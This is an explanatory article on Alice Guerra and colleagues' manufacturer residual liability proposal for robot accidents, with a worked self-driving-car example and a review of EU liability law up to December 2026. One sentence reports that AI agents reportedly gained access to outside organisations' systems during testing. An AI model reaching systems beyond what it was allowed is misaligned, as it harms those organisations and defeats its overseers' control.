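# Alice Guerra's robot liability proposal and the EU debate on liability for AI

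## Who pays when a robot causes an accident: the legal question and the EU's attempts to answer it

Manufacturer residual liability (MRL) is a proposed rule under which the manufacturer pays if a robot injures someone and no human was negligent. The economist Alice Guerra (University of Bologna) developed it with Francesco Parisi, who holds posts in law at the University of Minnesota and in economics at Bologna, and Daniel Pi, then at the University of Maine School of Law. In two companion papers published online in 2021, they asked how the law should divide the cost of robot accidents to give the people who could prevent them a reason to do so.

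The European Union has been working on much the same question since 2017 and has settled part of it. Member states must write new EU rules on defective products, including software, into national law by 9 December 2026. A companion proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone was at fault for harm from AI, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew it in 2025. Guerra, Parisi and Pi finished their papers before the Commission proposed either text, so neither paper assesses them.

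### Care, activity and the loss left over

Tort law decides when a person who causes harm must compensate the person who suffers it. Harvard University's *Legal Theory* describes negligence and strict liability as the two most prominent standards. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they failed to take the care the law requires, for example by speeding. Under strict liability, injurers pay whether or not they were at fault.

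Some accidents happen even when everyone takes due care. For example, a careful driver may hit a careful pedestrian on a wet night. The loss from such an accident is called the residual loss, and whoever must bear it has residual liability. Under a negligence rule, the pedestrian bears the loss, because nobody was at fault and so nobody owes compensation. Under strict liability, the driver must compensate the pedestrian despite having taken due care.

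Economists also separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2005) treats how fast to drive as a question of care and whether to drive at all as a question of activity. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is roughly ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000, according to *Sharing residual liability*, an earlier paper that Guerra co-wrote.

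A court applying a negligence rule asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) showed that people therefore drive too much under negligence, even though both rules lead them to drive carefully. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a careful drive across town is worth 20 cents to the driver, after fuel and time, and exposes pedestrians to 30 cents of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the careful driver never has to pay for that harm and so takes the trip, which leaves society 10 cents worse off. Under strict liability, the driver expects to pay the 30 cents and stays at home.

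When the injurer is a business, the same thing happens through prices. Shavell's example is a taxi trade in which all the drivers are careful. Under a negligence rule they have no liability costs, so competition pushes fares down to the cost of running the cab, and people take more rides than they would if fares included the cost of injuries to pedestrians. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of those injuries, and demand falls.

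Strict liability looks better than negligence until we consider that pedestrians also choose how much to walk. If drivers are strictly liable to every careful pedestrian, pedestrians have a reason to cross the street with care but no reason to walk fewer miles. Under a negligence rule, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both amounts right, because each side would have to bear the full loss, and a liability rule can only divide that loss between them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity matters more.

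In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) credit Shavell with a more general point about precautions that courts cannot verify. Negligence law gives no one a reason to take such a precaution, because a judge cannot tell whether anyone took it. Leaving aside costs passed on through prices, only the party who will bear the loss when nobody is found negligent has a reason to take it. The classic example is the activity level, and for robots the paper adds the manufacturer's spending on research.

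Shavell's model assumes that people are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run, and it leaves out who ends up richer or poorer. Its result is about incentives and does not settle who ought, in fairness, to pay for a stranger's injury.

### Why robots strain these rules

A human driver slows down partly for fear of a lawsuit. A robot has no money or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability does not affect its behaviour. Guerra and colleagues argue that negligence does not meaningfully apply to robots. How often a robot errs depends on the quality of its algorithm, which depends on how much the manufacturer invested in research. They class that research as a "durable precaution" because a manufacturer that has developed a safer algorithm is unlikely to lose that knowledge, whereas a driver has to take care on every trip.

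Liability therefore has to influence the behaviour of the people around the robot. Guerra and her co-authors consider the operator, the victim and the manufacturer. The operator is the person who uses the robot and keeps some control over it, whether by overriding its decisions or only by maintaining it and heeding its warnings. The victim is a third party harmed by the robot's decision. The manufacturer develops, produces and sells the robot, and they treat it as a single firm even where a separate company wrote the software. They leave out robots that run without human control, because these have no operator whose behaviour the law could influence.

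It is also hard to tell why a robot acts as it does, because its decision procedure may be too complex for a person to follow and may change as the robot learns. An operator who cannot follow the robot's reasoning has little basis for overriding it, and will often be wrong to try, because the robot usually decides better than a person would. Guerra and her coauthors expect robots to cause far less harm than the humans they replace, so a rule that discourages people from using them could also lead to harm. After an accident, a victim who has to prove what went wrong has the same difficulty understanding the robot's decisions.

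Guerra and colleagues distinguish a malfunction, such as a software bug that stops the robot from doing what its designers intended, from a design limitation, where the robot responds harmfully to a situation its designers did not anticipate. They think ordinary product liability law can deal with malfunctions. Design limitations are harder because there may be no fault in the product. More research might have prevented the accident, but courts have no direct information about how much research would have been worthwhile, so they can hardly find a manufacturer negligent for doing too little.

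### A car on a slippery road

One example in Guerra's proposal is a self-driving car whose algorithm could not detect that a stretch of road was unusually slippery. A fuller version of this example makes the rules easier to compare.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a street at a speed that would be safe on an ordinary surface. A human supervisor sits at the controls, watching the road and ready to take over, and has kept up with maintenance and installed every update. Nothing on the map or in the sensor readings indicates that the surface ahead is slick. The car skids and breaks the leg of a pedestrian who was crossing with care, causing €100,000 in losses. The brakes and steering worked properly, and the harm came from the speed the car had selected. If the brakes had failed, Guerra and colleagues would regard the crash as an accident that merely happens to involve a robot.

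Under a negligence rule, the supervisor, who was careful, owes nothing, and the pedestrian, who was also careful, bears the whole €100,000 loss. Strict liability for operators would make the supervisor pay, which would give the supervisor a reason to use the car less. Of the three, only the manufacturer could have made the car better at coping with a slick road, for instance by building cars that learn where roads are slippery and pass the information on to other cars. But Guerra and her co-authors did not think that conventional product liability law would hold the manufacturer liable, since a designer cannot account for every special circumstance, and failing to do so is not a design flaw. They were writing in 2021, before the EU rewrote its product liability law.

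### The EU files since 2017

In the EU the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on them. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot table one itself. The main steps on liability for robots and AI, several of which the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records, have been these:

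- 2017: Parliament passed a resolution that raised the idea of electronic personhood, a legal status under which a robot itself could be liable for damage.
- 2020: Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. "Operator" has a wider meaning in that resolution than in the 2021 papers, and can include a company that supports the system from a distance.
- 28 September 2022: The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD), to ease proof in fault-based claims over AI. Alongside it came a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), under which manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault.
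- 23 October 2024: Parliament and the Council signed the revised PLD.
- February 2025: The Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the AILD.
- 6 October 2025: The withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The Commission justified the withdrawal by citing "no foreseeable agreement" in its work programme, and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or try a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. This was a forecast, since Parliament had not yet taken a position. According to the European Parliament, its lead committee had planned votes for early 2026, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had shown interest in continuing. But the forecast had some basis. Members of the lead committee had disagreed in December 2024 about whether the EU needed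 harmonised rules for AI, and in May 2025 the Internal Market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection.

The Commission gave a similar account when Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that governments in the Council had shown "big reluctance" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The two explanations are compatible, since a Commission looking for laws to cut would naturally consider one that governments did not want.

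On 3 December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to go to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Fault-based claims over AI are therefore governed by national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, with no common EU rules to help the claimant.

### Where things stand in December 2026

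Pressure for a new AI liability law grew in autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI safety, was enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of Parliament's negotiators on that law, disagrees. According to Soares, he objects that fines under the AI Act punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

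In the October debate, the Socialists urged the Commission to bring the directive back, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, as Stanciuc recounts. Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the AI Act and the revised PLD already cover parts of the problem. The calls for a new law came from members of Parliament, who cannot start the legislative process without the Commission.

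The revised PLD is going ahead and covers products that reach the EU market, or enter commercial service there, after 8 December 2026, under the corrected text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which left out 9 December itself. The correction appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

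A directive does not apply directly, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law, and progress has been slow. In June 2026 only Hungary had finished, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warned that a number of countries might struggle to meet the deadline. Lithuania and Croatia had also adopted their laws by August. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted twelve more countries with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) with no known public progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated 17 August 2026) lists the same three countries as finished. More have probably finished since, because Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt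 their laws in the autumn.

In the case of the pedestrian on the slippery road, the law governing a claim against the manufacturer depends on when the car first went on sale. If that was on or after 9 December 2026, the revised PLD applies, provided that the country has put the directive into its own law. If the car is older, the 1985 rules apply.

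## The proposal: manufacturers pay when no human was negligent

Under MRL, the pedestrian on the slippery road would not have to show that the car was defective. A court would make the manufacturer pay if the supervisor and the pedestrian had both taken due care. Guerra and colleagues describe the rule as a three-party version of strict liability for manufacturers. The manufacturer has a defence if the operator or the victim was negligent.

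### The four cases

Who bears the loss depends on which of the two humans was negligent:

| | Operator negligent | Operator careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim negligent** | Operator, victim or both, depending on the negligence rule | Victim |
| **Victim careful** | Operator | Manufacturer |

The top-left cell varies because lawmakers can combine MRL with any of three existing negligence rules. Under simple negligence, a negligent operator pays in full even if the victim was also negligent. Under contributory negligence, a negligent victim gets nothing. Under comparative negligence, which most civil law systems use, the court divides the loss according to how negligent each party was. The other three cells are the same under all three rules.

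In the original accident, both people were careful, so the manufacturer owes the pedestrian €100,000. If the car had warned of poor grip and the crash happened mainly because the supervisor ignored the alert, the supervisor owes the €100,000. If the supervisor was careful and the pedestrian ran out from between parked vans, the pedestrian bears the loss. If both were careless, the supervisor owes everything under simple negligence and nothing under contributory negligence. Under comparative negligence, a court that put 70% of the blame on the supervisor would award the pedestrian €70,000. The manufacturer pays nothing in any of these variations.

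Guerra and colleagues list several kinds of operator negligence, including ignoring an alert, using a surgical robot on the wrong patient, taking a robotic vessel out in weather too bad for sailing, altering the software and skipping maintenance.

MRL adds liability for design limitations to ordinary product liability law. Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, explains that product liability encourages a manufacturer to make a product good enough to escape a finding of defect. Once the product is that good, the law gives the manufacturer no further reason to improve it. Under MRL, the manufacturer still has a reason to improve the product, because every accident that better research would have prevented costs it money.

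### The model

Guerra and colleagues start from the total cost to society of accidents and of preventing them:

(wz/r) · p(x, y) · L + wx + zy + r

| Symbol | Meaning | In the road example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Operator's activity level | How far the car drives |
| x | Operator's care per unit of activity | Attention to the road on each mile |
| z | Victim's activity level | How much the pedestrian walks near traffic |
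| y | Victim's care per unit of activity | Looking before each crossing |
| r | Manufacturer's investment, including safety research | Work on detecting slippery roads |
| p(x, y) | Accident probability before adjusting for activity and research; it falls as either person takes more care | Chance of a collision |
| L | Loss if an accident happens | €100,000 |

The first term is the expected accident loss. It grows with both w and z, because an accident requires both the car and the pedestrian to be out, and it shrinks as r grows. The remaining terms are what the three parties spend on care and research. The best outcome for society maximises the value people get from driving and walking, minus this total.

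In the formula, w multiplies x because a supervisor has to pay attention on every mile. The research term, r, has no multiplier because research is a durable precaution, which doesn't have to be repeated for each mile.

Dividing by r also means that doubling the investment halves the expected loss. Real research is unlikely to be so regular, but Guerra and colleagues chose this form because it is easy to work with, and they report that their qualitative results hold for more general forms. With this form, human care also prevents fewer accidents as r rises, which is a result they want. For example, watching a car closely achieves little if the car hardly ever makes a mistake.

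### Why everyone takes care and the manufacturer invests

A careful operator pays only for care, which costs wx, while a careless one spends less on care but is liable for the expected accident loss. If courts set the standard of due care where a little more care would cost as much as it saves in accident losses, an operator who falls short of the standard adds more in liability than they save on care. The same reasoning applies to the victim, who goes uncompensated if careless.

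Since each expects the other to be careful, neither expects both to be negligent. The choice between simple, contributory and comparative negligence therefore does not affect incentives in the model. It would still matter in practice, because real people are sometimes careless at the same time.

When both humans are careful, the manufacturer bears the remaining losses. Its total cost is r + (wz/r)pL, its research spending plus its expected liability. It keeps investing until the last euro of research saves one euro of liability, which is also the socially optimal level of research. The manufacturer decides how much research is reasonable, so a court does not have to, and the manufacturer knows far more about the costs and benefits.

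Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let w = 100, z = 1 and pL = 1, with everyone's care held fixed. Expected liability is then 100/r, and the manufacturer minimises r + 100/r:

| Research spending (r) | Expected liability (100/r) | Total cost | Expected liability per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 0.05 |

The manufacturer does best by spending 10. If it did not have to pay for accidents, its only cost in the model would be r, and it would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety. The model leaves out other reasons real manufacturers have to spend on safety, such as product liability and their reputations.

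### Are safer robots cheaper?

A careful operator will not pay extra for a safer robot, because someone else bears the loss from any accident that happens despite that care. Buyers also cannot easily tell how safe a robot is when they buy it. Guerra and colleagues argue that MRL addresses both problems through the robot's price. A dangerous robot costs its manufacturer more in liability, so a competitor with a safer robot can charge less. Buyers who care only about price then choose the safer robot.

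In the example, raising research from 5 to 10 makes the robot safer and reduces the total cost from 25 to 20. Raising it from 10 to 20 makes the robot safer still but brings the total cost back up to 25. Safer robots are therefore cheaper only up to the optimum. This is consistent with the formal result that the cheapest robots in a competitive market will be "optimally safe", but it does not support the paper's broader statement that safer robots will be less expensive and more dangerous ones more expensive.

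The broader statement rests on a formula that sets the competitive price equal to wzpL/r², which is the liability that one more unit of research would save, not the cost of supplying a robot. In the example, the price under this formula falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25 as research rises from 5 to 10 to 20, but a manufacturer that charged 0.25 could not recover a total cost of 25.

Durable research is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of perfect competition. Suppose a manufacturer's robots are used four times as much, so w = 400. The best research budget only doubles, to 20, and expected liability is also 20, so the total cost per unit of use falls from 0.20 to 0.10. A large manufacturer can therefore undercut a small one that is just as well run. Only a few firms may remain in the market, and they would have less need to pass their savings on to buyers.

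### Charging for use

On its own, manufacturer residual liability (MRL) leads careful operators to use robots too much, just as a negligence rule leads careful drivers to drive too much. Guerra and colleagues prove that both operators and victims engage in their activities too much unless a price connects them to the manufacturer.

Their remedy is a usage fee, τ = (z/r)pL, which equals the expected liability from one more unit of use. At the best research level in the example, the fee is 0.1, so an operator would skip a trip that is worth only 0.05 after the cost of taking care. Through this percolation effect, the operator bears the cost even though the law makes only the manufacturer liable.

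The fee has to depend on how much the owner uses the robot. If the manufacturer adds its expected liability to the purchase price, buyers will buy the right number of robots, provided they perceive the risk correctly. But once they own one, they pay nothing extra in liability for another trip. A manufacturer could avoid this by charging per mile or per operation, since robots can record their own use.

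Manufacturers have a reason to make robots safer even if they pass on all their liability, because a robot with a high fee is harder to sell. In the example, an operator who pays for both research and liability would choose the robot that costs 20 in total over the two that cost 25.

Guerra and colleagues considered making operators bear the residual loss instead, and leaving them to demand safer robots. They concluded that operators would have less influence over manufacturers than manufacturers would have over operators. Operators could insist that manufacturers insure them, or buy safety upgrades, but they would struggle to judge the quality of what they were getting, because the safety of an algorithm is much harder for an operator to measure than mileage is for a manufacturer.

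MRL also gives manufacturers a reason to deal with old robots, since they remain liable for the accidents these robots cause. Manufacturers could offer free upgrades, set expiry dates or lease robots instead of selling them. This incentive disappears if the manufacturer has gone out of business. For such cases, the authors suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence, or having inspectors withdraw its certification.

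### Who collects the evidence

To get compensation under an ordinary negligence rule, a victim has to prove that the operator was careless. Under MRL, a careful victim can get compensation from the manufacturer without proving this, and so has less reason to investigate the operator. That might seem to let careless operators escape liability.

Guerra and colleagues expect the manufacturer, rather than the victim, to gather evidence of the operator's negligence, because the manufacturer avoids paying if it can prove it. The manufacturer can also design the product to record that evidence, with a black box in a car or a decision log in a surgical robot. A victim of a surgical robot would struggle to reconstruct what the surgeon did, whereas the manufacturer would have a record. Operators who know this have more reason to be careful. Where MRL is combined with contributory or comparative negligence,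 Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to monitor victims too.

The manufacturer has a conflict of interest, because it decides what the robot records and gains if the record shows human error. It could also issue so many warnings that almost every operator ignores one. These problems don't arise in the model because it assumes that courts judge care correctly, and the authors leave imperfect information about care to future work. Parisi suggests that where a third party is no better placed than the victim to gather evidence, the law could presume negligence and make the people involved prove that they were careful.

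### Why the result is second-best

Economists call a solution second-best when some constraint prevents the ideal outcome. Here the constraint is that some potential victims do not pay the usage fee. If the victim is a passenger in a self-driving taxi, the fare can include the cost of liability. But pedestrians, like the one on the slippery road, have no contract with anyone and pay no fee, so they will walk near robot cars more than they would if they took the whole risk into account.

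Guerra and colleagues accept this because they think the robot's safety matters most, followed by how much operators use it, and then by how much potential victims go out. They acknowledge that this ranking is an empirical question. They say that if victims' activity were the main source of risk, lawmakers could consider making someone else bear the residual loss.

Overuse also affects how much the manufacturer spends on research. Suppose that without a fee the operator in the example uses the robot 144 times instead of 100. The manufacturer then does best by spending 12 on research instead of 10. That is the right amount for 144 uses, but society would be better off with fewer uses and less research.

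### What the proposal leaves out

The model leaves out robots that run without human control, and it assumes competitive markets. Because it treats the manufacturer as a single firm, it does not determine how a carmaker and its software supplier should split the cost of damages. The extensions that Guerra and colleagues leave to others include imperfect markets, risk-averse operators, and separate liability for programmers.

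They also acknowledge that nobody can observe the rule in practice, so they can offer only "theoretical conjectures" about how it would work. They call for experiments and empirical studies comparing it with other rules, but the paper contains none. The worked example above has the same limitation, since it shows what follows from the assumptions but not whether manufacturers would behave that way.

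MRL also leaves a gap when a negligent operator cannot pay. Suppose the supervisor ignored the warning about poor grip and has only €20,000. The pedestrian is left €80,000 short and has no claim on the manufacturer, because a human was negligent. The pedestrian would have been better off if the supervisor had been careful and the car had skidded anyway. In court, the pedestrian would therefore want to show that the supervisor did nothing wrong, while the manufacturer would try to prove negligence.

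In 2005, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed a rule with a confusingly similar name, "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the manufacturer pays what an insolvent user cannot. Guerra and colleagues distinguish MRL from it and say that the efficiency of their own rule does not depend on the operator's assets. That is true of accidents in which the operator was careful. But the threat of damages is also supposed to make operators careful, and it is weaker for an operator with few assets.

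### How the idea developed

The proposal grew out of two earlier lines of work, one of which was *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2015). That paper adapted the standard accident model to machines that act with little or no human guidance. Guerra and Pi looked for rules that would encourage consumers to adopt safer technology and manufacturers to develop it. They favoured a "tailored negligence standard" for the period before everyone has adopted the technology, but found no way to improve on the standard model's treatment of activity levels. The usage fee in the 2021 proposal addresses activity levels.

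The other line of work concerned accidents between two careful people. In *Sharing residual liability* (2016), Emanuela Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi asked who should bear the loss. They divided the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle for deciding who should pay for accidents, into several factors, including how risky and how valuable each person's activity is. In one of their examples, a truck and a car collide in bad weather. Both drivers were careful, and only the car is damaged. They argue that the drivers should share the loss if the truck's trip is more valuable but also riskier.

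They also showed that people still take due care however the law divides this residual loss, so lawmakers can use it to influence something else. In 2016 that was how much each of the two parties drove or walked. The robot papers instead place the whole loss on a third party, the manufacturer, to influence its research.

Guerra and colleagues do not compare manufacturer residual liability (MRL) with splitting the residual loss between manufacturer and operator. They write that residual liability "can only be placed on one party", although two of them had argued five years earlier for sharing it. Sharing weakens incentives, because only a party that bears the full loss has a full incentive to reduce it. But where a manufacturer cannot measure use, and so cannot charge for it, splitting the loss would give both manufacturer and operator some reason to reduce the risk.

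Parisi later extended the rule beyond robots, under the name "third-party residual liability". If two careful swimmers collided in a pool, its operator would pay. The operator would then have a reason to improve safety beyond fixing a faulty diving board, and could charge swimmers by the hour to cover the risk. A toll road company would pay for accidents between careful drivers caused by risks it controlled, and could install cameras to find out who had been careless.

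The extension complicates the slippery-road case if the street is a toll road, because the road company could have treated the surface and the carmaker could have built a car that detected that it was slippery. Parisi's model has only one third party, so it does not determine how the two companies would divide the €100,000.

Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024), with Levi Seidel as a fourth author, synthesized the earlier papers in *Robotic Torts*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction. The chapter's summary restates the case for MRL.

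Guerra does not appear to have published anything on the subject since. As of July 2026, the University of Bologna's list of Guerra's publications has seven items from 2025 and 2026, on subjects such as pre-trial bargaining, patents and teenage gambling. None is about liability for robots or AI. The closest recent activity is a guest editorship of a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Psychology* on interactions between humans and AI, which Guerra's university profile mentions.

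## How the proposal compares with electronic personhood, the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive

Guerra, Parisi and Pi discussed electronic personhood in the first of their 2021 papers. They did not make this section's comparison of manufacturer residual liability (MRL) with the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive.

### Electronic personhood

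In its resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to consider all possible legal solutions for damage caused by robots, and gave six examples. The last, in paragraph 59(f), was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, a legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The other five concerned how to fund compensation, and included compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

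The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its *Civil law rules on robotics* page. The resolution asked the Commission to study electronic personhood and stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. The first of the 2021 papers therefore slightly overstates Parliament's position when it describes Parliament as having proposed electronic personhood.

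The best argument for electronic personhood is that it gives the victim one obvious party to sue. If a robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory, even its manufacturer cannot fully foresee what it will do. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car might have to choose between suing the supervisor, the owner, the carmaker and a software supplier. With personhood, the pedestrian would sue the car, and the law could require someone to register it and provide it with capital or insurance. Company law already works much like this, since a customer can sue a firm without finding out which employee made the mistake.

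In the slippery-road example, the car would owe the pedestrian €100,000. If the car had the money, the pedestrian would be as well off as under MRL.

Liability does not deter robots, so the effect on safety would depend on who supplied the money. Parliament left open whether contributors would pay a one-off fee when a robot went on sale or make periodic payments during its life. With a flat fee, a manufacturer whose cars often skid would pay the same as one whose cars seldom do, and it would save nothing by doing more research. Contributions that rose with each accident would be closer to manufacturer residual liability (MRL).

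Limited liability would also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to spend on research. In the earlier numerical example, a manufacturer that bore the whole loss spent 10. If it had to cover only the first €60,000 of each €100,000 loss, it would minimise r + 60/r and spend about 7.7. Parliament considered such limits for property damage, but opposed restricting compensation for other harm merely because a robot caused it.

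Guerra, Parisi and Pi suggested ways to fund compensation with or without personhood. The law could require a bond or an escrow account (money that a third party holds in reserve) for robots likely to harm others. It could also assign assets to a robot and add a small share of its earnings to them, with the manufacturer or operator covering any claim larger than those assets. A €100,000 bond would pay for the pedestrian's broken leg whether or not the car was a legal person.

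Guerra and her colleagues also sketched a more ambitious scheme in which investors would own robots much as shareholders own companies. Safer robots would earn more and attract more capital, and dangerous ones would disappear from the market. This would give investors a reason to care about safety, but they would need some way to recognise it, and in the researchers' own model buyers cannot easily tell how safe a robot is. They left these ideas to future research.

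Personhood made little progress in the EU. The National Law Review reported that the Commission responded to the resolution in May 2017 with plans on product liability, product safety, certification and insurance. By October 2020 Parliament had also dropped the idea, and its resolution on liability for AI started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The revised PLD gives robots no legal status either.

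### The AI Liability Directive

The AILD, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have kept each country's fault rules and made them easier for claimants to use. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that a claimant usually has to prove the damage, someone's fault and a causal link between them. The Commission argued that AI can make this prohibitively difficult.

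Under Article 3, a claimant with a plausible case could ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, as defined in the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's summary, courts could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, with safeguards for trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

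Article 4 covered causation for AI systems generally, with extra conditions for those that were not high-risk. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. If the breach was also reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had, though the defendant could rebut that presumption.

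Suppose the law requires supervisors to install safety updates, and the supervisor of the skidding car skipped one that would have improved the car's detection of slippery roads. The pedestrian can prove that the supervisor skipped the update and that the car's speed caused the crash. Proving that the updated software would have chosen a lower speed is much harder, and Article 4 was designed to address that difficulty.

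The strongest point in the AILD's favour was its breadth. The European Commission notes that any victim can bring a fault-based claim against any wrongdoer, for any harm covered by national law. Such claims could help a job applicant whom a recruitment program had rejected because of her sex, for example, whereas the revised PLD does not cover discrimination on its own. But the Commission acknowledged in 2022 that the problems it was trying to anticipate had not yet appeared in any court cases, because most of the AI systems it had in mind were not on the market.

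Making fault easier to prove does not help a victim when nobody was at fault. The directive covered only fault-based claims under Article 1, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows. In the original slippery-road accident, the pedestrian might obtain the car's logs under Article 3, but they would show that the supervisor was careful. If the carmaker had also met its legal duties, there would be no breach to link to the skid under Article 4, and the pedestrian would receive no compensation under the AILD. Under MRL, the manufacturer would owe €100,000 because the supervisor and the pedestrian had both been careful.

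The pedestrian might still have another claim. The Commission gives the example of a traffic victim who can sue the driver for fault, the producer for a defect and the vehicle's owner under a national strict liability rule. These rules usually cover particular technologies, such as motor vehicles and aircraft, so the gap that the AILD left is likely to matter more for other robots, such as surgical ones.

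MRL and the AILD could have complemented each other. MRL still requires courts to decide whether the operator was negligent, and it relies on the manufacturer's records for evidence. A disclosure duty like the one in Article 3 of the AILD would have let victims examine those records.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

Guerra and colleagues assumed that product liability law would not reach the carmaker in the slippery-road case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) weakens that assumption. According to the recitals (the explanatory part) of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software is now a product, even if customers use it through the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside a commercial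 activity.

If the driving software was defective, the pedestrian could claim the full loss from the carmaker or the software supplier. MRL assumes a single manufacturer, so it does not address claims against more than one firm. EU lawmakers call these firms "economic operators", a term that covers manufacturers, importers and distributors but not the person who uses the robot.

Under Article 7 of the revised Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. They assess the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim believed.

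Recital 32 comes close to MRL. It states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive but do not create obligations on their own. Recital 32 would apply to a car that had taught itself to take the street faster, but it applies less clearly to the slippery-road case, where the car drove at its ordinary speed on an unusual surface.

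A court could therefore go either way. The pedestrian could argue that roads often become slippery and that a car sold to drive itself should allow for this. The carmaker could reply that neither the map nor the sensor readings gave any warning, and that a careful human would have skidded too. The pedestrian could not win just by pointing to a newer car that detects slippery roads, because under Article 7 a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. Under MRL, the manufacturer would pay regardless of these arguments.

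### Proof, defences and updates

The pedestrian has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the carmaker must disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume that the car was defective if:

- the carmaker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking a data log that the law requires; or
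- an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

Perhaps none of these presumptions applies to the skid. A further presumption covers cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity. The pedestrian then has to show only that a defect was likely. The European Parliament and Council add that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish such difficulty. The carmaker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

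Even if the car was defective, the carmaker can use the development-risk defence. It must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the car went on sale or while it remained under the carmaker's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a carmaker could not plead ignorance of a detection method that a rival had published. Article 18 lets member states keep existing exclusions of the defence, and introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them.

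MRL has no such defence. A manufacturer would pay even for harm from a danger that nobody could have discovered, so courts would not have to work out what more research might have found. The drawback is that manufacturers, and through them operators, would also pay for accidents that no research at the time could have prevented.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 of the revised Product Liability Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software under the manufacturer's control, or by a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A carmaker keeps this control after the sale if it can send updates to its cars. The directive does not itself oblige manufacturers to provide updates, and under its recitals they are not liable for a missing security update if they supplied it and the owner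 failed to install it.

The MRL proposal sets no end date for a manufacturer's liability for an old robot. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Defective cars and careless people

The rules differ most clearly when the car is defective and a person was also careless. The table shows what the manufacturer would owe for the pedestrian's €100,000 loss if each rule stood alone, assuming that no defence applies:

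| | Under MRL | Under the revised PLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Both people careful, car defective** | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| **Both people careful, car not defective** | €100,000 | Nothing |
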